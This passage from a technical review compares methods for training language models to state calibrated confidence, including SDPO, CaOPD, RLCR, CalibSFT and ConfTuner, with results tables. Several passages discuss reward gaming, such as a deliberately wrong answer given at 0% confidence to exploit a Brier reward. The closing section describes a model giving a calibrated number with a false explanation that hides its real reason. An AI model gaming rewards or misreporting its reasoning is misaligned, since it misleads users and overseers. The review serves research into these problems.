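| None | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 |
| SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 |
| SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 |

SDFT and SDPO both made the model more confident, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank. According to the paper's text, self-distillation generally widens the gap, but its figures show the gap narrowing for both methods in all four combinations of model and task. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the gap narrowed only slightly, from 32.4 points to 32.0 with SDFT and 31.1 with SDPO.

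Mean confidence rose in every case, consistent with the argument, and a model that is right half the time with 97% confidence is still badly overconfident. But these results don't show that self-distillation made calibration worse overall, or that seeing the solution caused the remaining overconfidence. Ordinary GRPO doesn't use a copy of the model that sees the solution, yet its expected calibration error was higher than SDPO's in three of the four combinations.

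The average gap can also hide a loss of information. On tool use, Qwen3-8B initially gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 40% of comparisons. After SDFT, it did so in only 9%, because it stated almost 100% confidence for everything. This is the clearest harm in the data, though the same measure improved for Qwen3-8B in chemistry and for the other model, Olmo-3-7B, on tool use.

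### Replacing the copied number

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the copy's guidance on reasoning but replaces its confidence:

1. The model answers a training question eight times, and a checker calculates the share of correct answers.
2. The model writes an attempt that ends with a stated confidence. The training system overwrites this number with the measured share, such as 0.375 for three correct answers out of eight.
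3. The system makes the same replacement in the copy's prompt.
4. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's, as in ordinary self-distillation.

The system remeasures the success rate as the model improves, so the target stays current. SDPO already produces several attempts at each question, so measuring the rate takes little extra computation, but SDFT has to generate additional attempts.

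The last column of the next table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Training, Qwen3-8B on chemistry | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap, in points | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 48.1 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
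| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | −11.8 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 12.9 | 0.177 | 0.156 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | −3.3 | 0.134 | 0.158 |

CaOPD greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But after SDFT with CaOPD, the model would still have scored better by giving its confidence as 50% every time. Its confidence scored better than a constant answer only with SDPO. The results on tool use followed the same pattern.

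Another limit is that CaOPD gives every attempt at a question the same target, whether the attempt is right or wrong. The model can learn to judge how hard a question is for it, but not whether it has just made a mistake.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make confidence part of the reward instead. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

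R = r − (q − r)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the 40% example, the model gets an average reward of 0.16 if it states 0.40 and about −0.18 if it states 0.98.

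The Brier score alone would be a dangerous reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that answer earns 0, less than the 0.16 an honest attempt earns on average. Not every proper scoring rule would prevent this strategy. Reporting the true probability also maximizes the expected logarithmic score, but that score's penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score in RLCR, the honest attempt would earn about −0.27 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

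Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward from how certain a user needs an answer to be. The user wants an answer only if its chance of being right, p, is at least t. The model earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for "I don't know". Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which matches or exceeds the reward for "I don't know" exactly when p is at least t. If the model states a confidence and the system answers only when that confidence is at least t, averaging the reward equally over all thresholds gives RLCR's formula.

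Wu and colleagues first put the threshold t directly in the prompt. The model hardly adjusted its refusals to the threshold, and it refused too often even when the user accepted any risk. Asking the model for a confidence score and applying the threshold afterwards worked better.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

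| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

They also trained a second model to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness. This pair had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, slightly worse than RLCR, which uses a single model.

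### The disputed cost in accuracy

The proof shows that accuracy and calibration don't conflict for a model that has fully optimised the reward, but it doesn't rule out interference during training. Several later studies compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, including *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The table shows some of their results on the kind of task used for training.

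| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% |
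| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 74.5% | 65.8% |

Accuracy doesn't always fall, but losses aren't rare. Researchers who compared RLCR with their own methods reported the largest losses, and they may have tuned RLCR less carefully than its developers did.

Another possible reason is the way the reward is calculated. When the model states a confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, getting the answer right adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. A model that learns early on to state low confidence on hard questions may then have little incentive to get better at them. None of these studies tested this explanation.

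### Confidence that stays on a few high values

Wang and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to maths questions, even though many of the answers were wrong. This is a different obstacle, because reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, and these models rarely stated low ones.

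The expected update to each confidence value is provably proportional to how often the model already states that value. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states either 0.95 or 0.40. If it states 0.40 on half of its attempts, the expected update towards 0.40 is about 25 times as large as if it did so on 1% of them. A model that is almost always overconfident therefore gets the weakest correction.

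Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had become less overconfident on average, but its confidence didn't vary much with the difficulty of the problems.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question with a 40% success rate, right answers get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20. The targets still average 0.40 across the 50 answers, but unlike CaOPD's targets, they separate right answers from wrong ones.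 Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of these answers but reasoning only from the correct ones.

Starting RLCR from this point lowered its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly. Calibration improved for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, too.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling a number at all. They take the model's probability for every value from 0% to 100%, work out the squared error each value would give, and train on the average:

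Loss = Σ qᵢ · (r − i/100)², summed over i from 0 to 100

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model states i%. This removes the randomness of which number the model happens to state, but it does not fully solve the problem Wang and colleagues describe, because a value with a very low probability still gets a very small update. That may be one reason the results varied so much between models. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

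### Predicting the outcome first

The methods so far train the stated number. In October 2026, the team behind CaOPD took a less direct approach. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, ask the model for a prediction and use its mistakes to decide which attempts deserve more weight:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. The same model reads the task and its attempt, without the result, and predicts success or failure or says that it is unsure.
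3. A checker determines the actual result.
4. If a prediction of success or failure was wrong, training multiplies the attempt's loss by 1 + α. Otherwise the loss stays the same.

The extra weight goes to attempts whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, whether they succeeded or failed. Nothing trains the predictions directly, so they can improve only because the model makes them with the same parameters it uses for the attempts.

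The main measure is the failure rate among attempts that the model predicted would succeed. The table shows this rate for Olmo-3-7B over the last five training steps, with SDPO as the base method. One control applied the extra weight to randomly chosen attempts, and the other applied it to all failures.

| Attempts with extra weight | Science questions | Tool use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.2% | 40.7% |
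| Random attempts | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 0.5 | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 1 | 23.9% | 33.6% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 2 | 24.9% | 38.2% |

On science questions, weighting all failures achieved about 70% of the best improvement without using any predictions. At the default α = 1, using predictions beat that control by only 1.1 points. On tool use, weighting failures hardly helped, but weighting random attempts achieved more than half of the best improvement. The predictions may add some benefit, but the best α differs between the tasks, and choosing it after seeing the results makes the advantage look larger.

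It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better calibration. The model rarely predicted failure on the science questions. If a model nearly always predicts success, its failure rate among predicted successes is close to its overall failure rate, so both fall when the answers improve. With the base method alone, the rate among predicted successes had already dropped from 75.3% early in training to 34.2%.

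The rule also treats chance outcomes as mistakes. A perfectly calibrated model that succeeds 40% of the time should predict failure, and it will be wrong in 40% of cases. The rule gives those attempts extra weight even though the model's judgement needs no correction.

The results were different for a personal assistant that worked over several turns of conversation, where the model more often expected to fail and then succeeded. With ordinary GRPO as the base method and α = 1, the share of correct predictions rose from 83.5% to 87.8%, and the failure rate among predicted successes fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. With α = 2, that failure rate fell further, to 2.5%, but only because the model almost always predicted failure, and the share of correct predictions dropped back to 84.0%.

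In these conversations, underconfident successes far outnumbered overconfident failures, even with self-distillation as the base method. Training with privileged context therefore does not always leave a model overconfident, which complicates the team's earlier argument.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

RLCR had an ECE of 0.21 on datasets it had not trained on, about half the untrained model's but seven times its own on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question from these datasets, the confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right. ConfTuner's results were also uneven. It reduced the Llama model's ECE from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia questions but only from 0.38 to 0.20 on questions designed to invite common misconceptions.

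More encouragingly, Wu and colleagues report that after training only on maths, their 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error on factual questions similar to those of much larger models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly. This supports their view that a model's ability to judge whether it will answer correctly is partly separate from its factual knowledge.

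The CaOPD paper similarly describes calibration as a general skill that transfers between tasks, but its evidence is mixed. After Qwen3-8B trained on tool use with CaOPD, its ECE in chemistry was 0.36, compared with 0.60 after ordinary SDFT. However, it was no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Training in chemistry had almost no effect on calibration in tool use, where the model's mean confidence was still 95% and its accuracy was 65%. The model seems to have learned roughly how confident to be on one kind of task, and to have applied this only sometimes to another.

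### A calibrated number with a false explanation

The Brier reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. Suppose a model chooses an answer because a note in the prompt recommends it, and has learned that such answers are right 40% of the time. It could state 40%, which would be perfectly calibrated, while falsely explaining its choice with a derivation that never mentions the note.

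Damani and colleagues' model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness. On the other datasets, it rose from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.46. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore remained, though writing analyses during training may have helped the model learn. When they had the model rewrite the analysis several times for the same answer, its stated confidence usually changed little.

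On maths problems, the analyses were mostly generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The model then became better at telling its correct maths answers from its incorrect ones, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. More specific analyses may therefore be useful, but the model learned to write them by imitating another model's criticism, so they don't necessarily describe the sources of its own doubts.

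CaOPD could even train a model to report a confidence that ignores what it has detected in its current attempt. If the model solves a question 40% of the time but detects an error in its current attempt, the training target is still 40%. Reporting 40% would not be honest about this attempt, even though it would be calibrated over many attempts.

Lee and Lee try to include the reasoning in the reward by asking the model for two confidence scores, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. Their method penalises a difference between the two scores when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On maths with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.18 and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

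However, this reward doesn't check the reasoning itself, so both numbers go up when bad reasoning reaches the right answer by luck, and down when a sound argument ends in a slip that makes the answer wrong. Confidence in the reasoning is therefore trained mainly as another estimate of whether the answer is right. Lee and Lee also had a language model judge whether the reasoning was correct, and found that confidence in the reasoning matched these judgements better than it did after RLCR. They acknowledge that the judge makes errors, and its judgements don't measure whether the reasoning was faithful.
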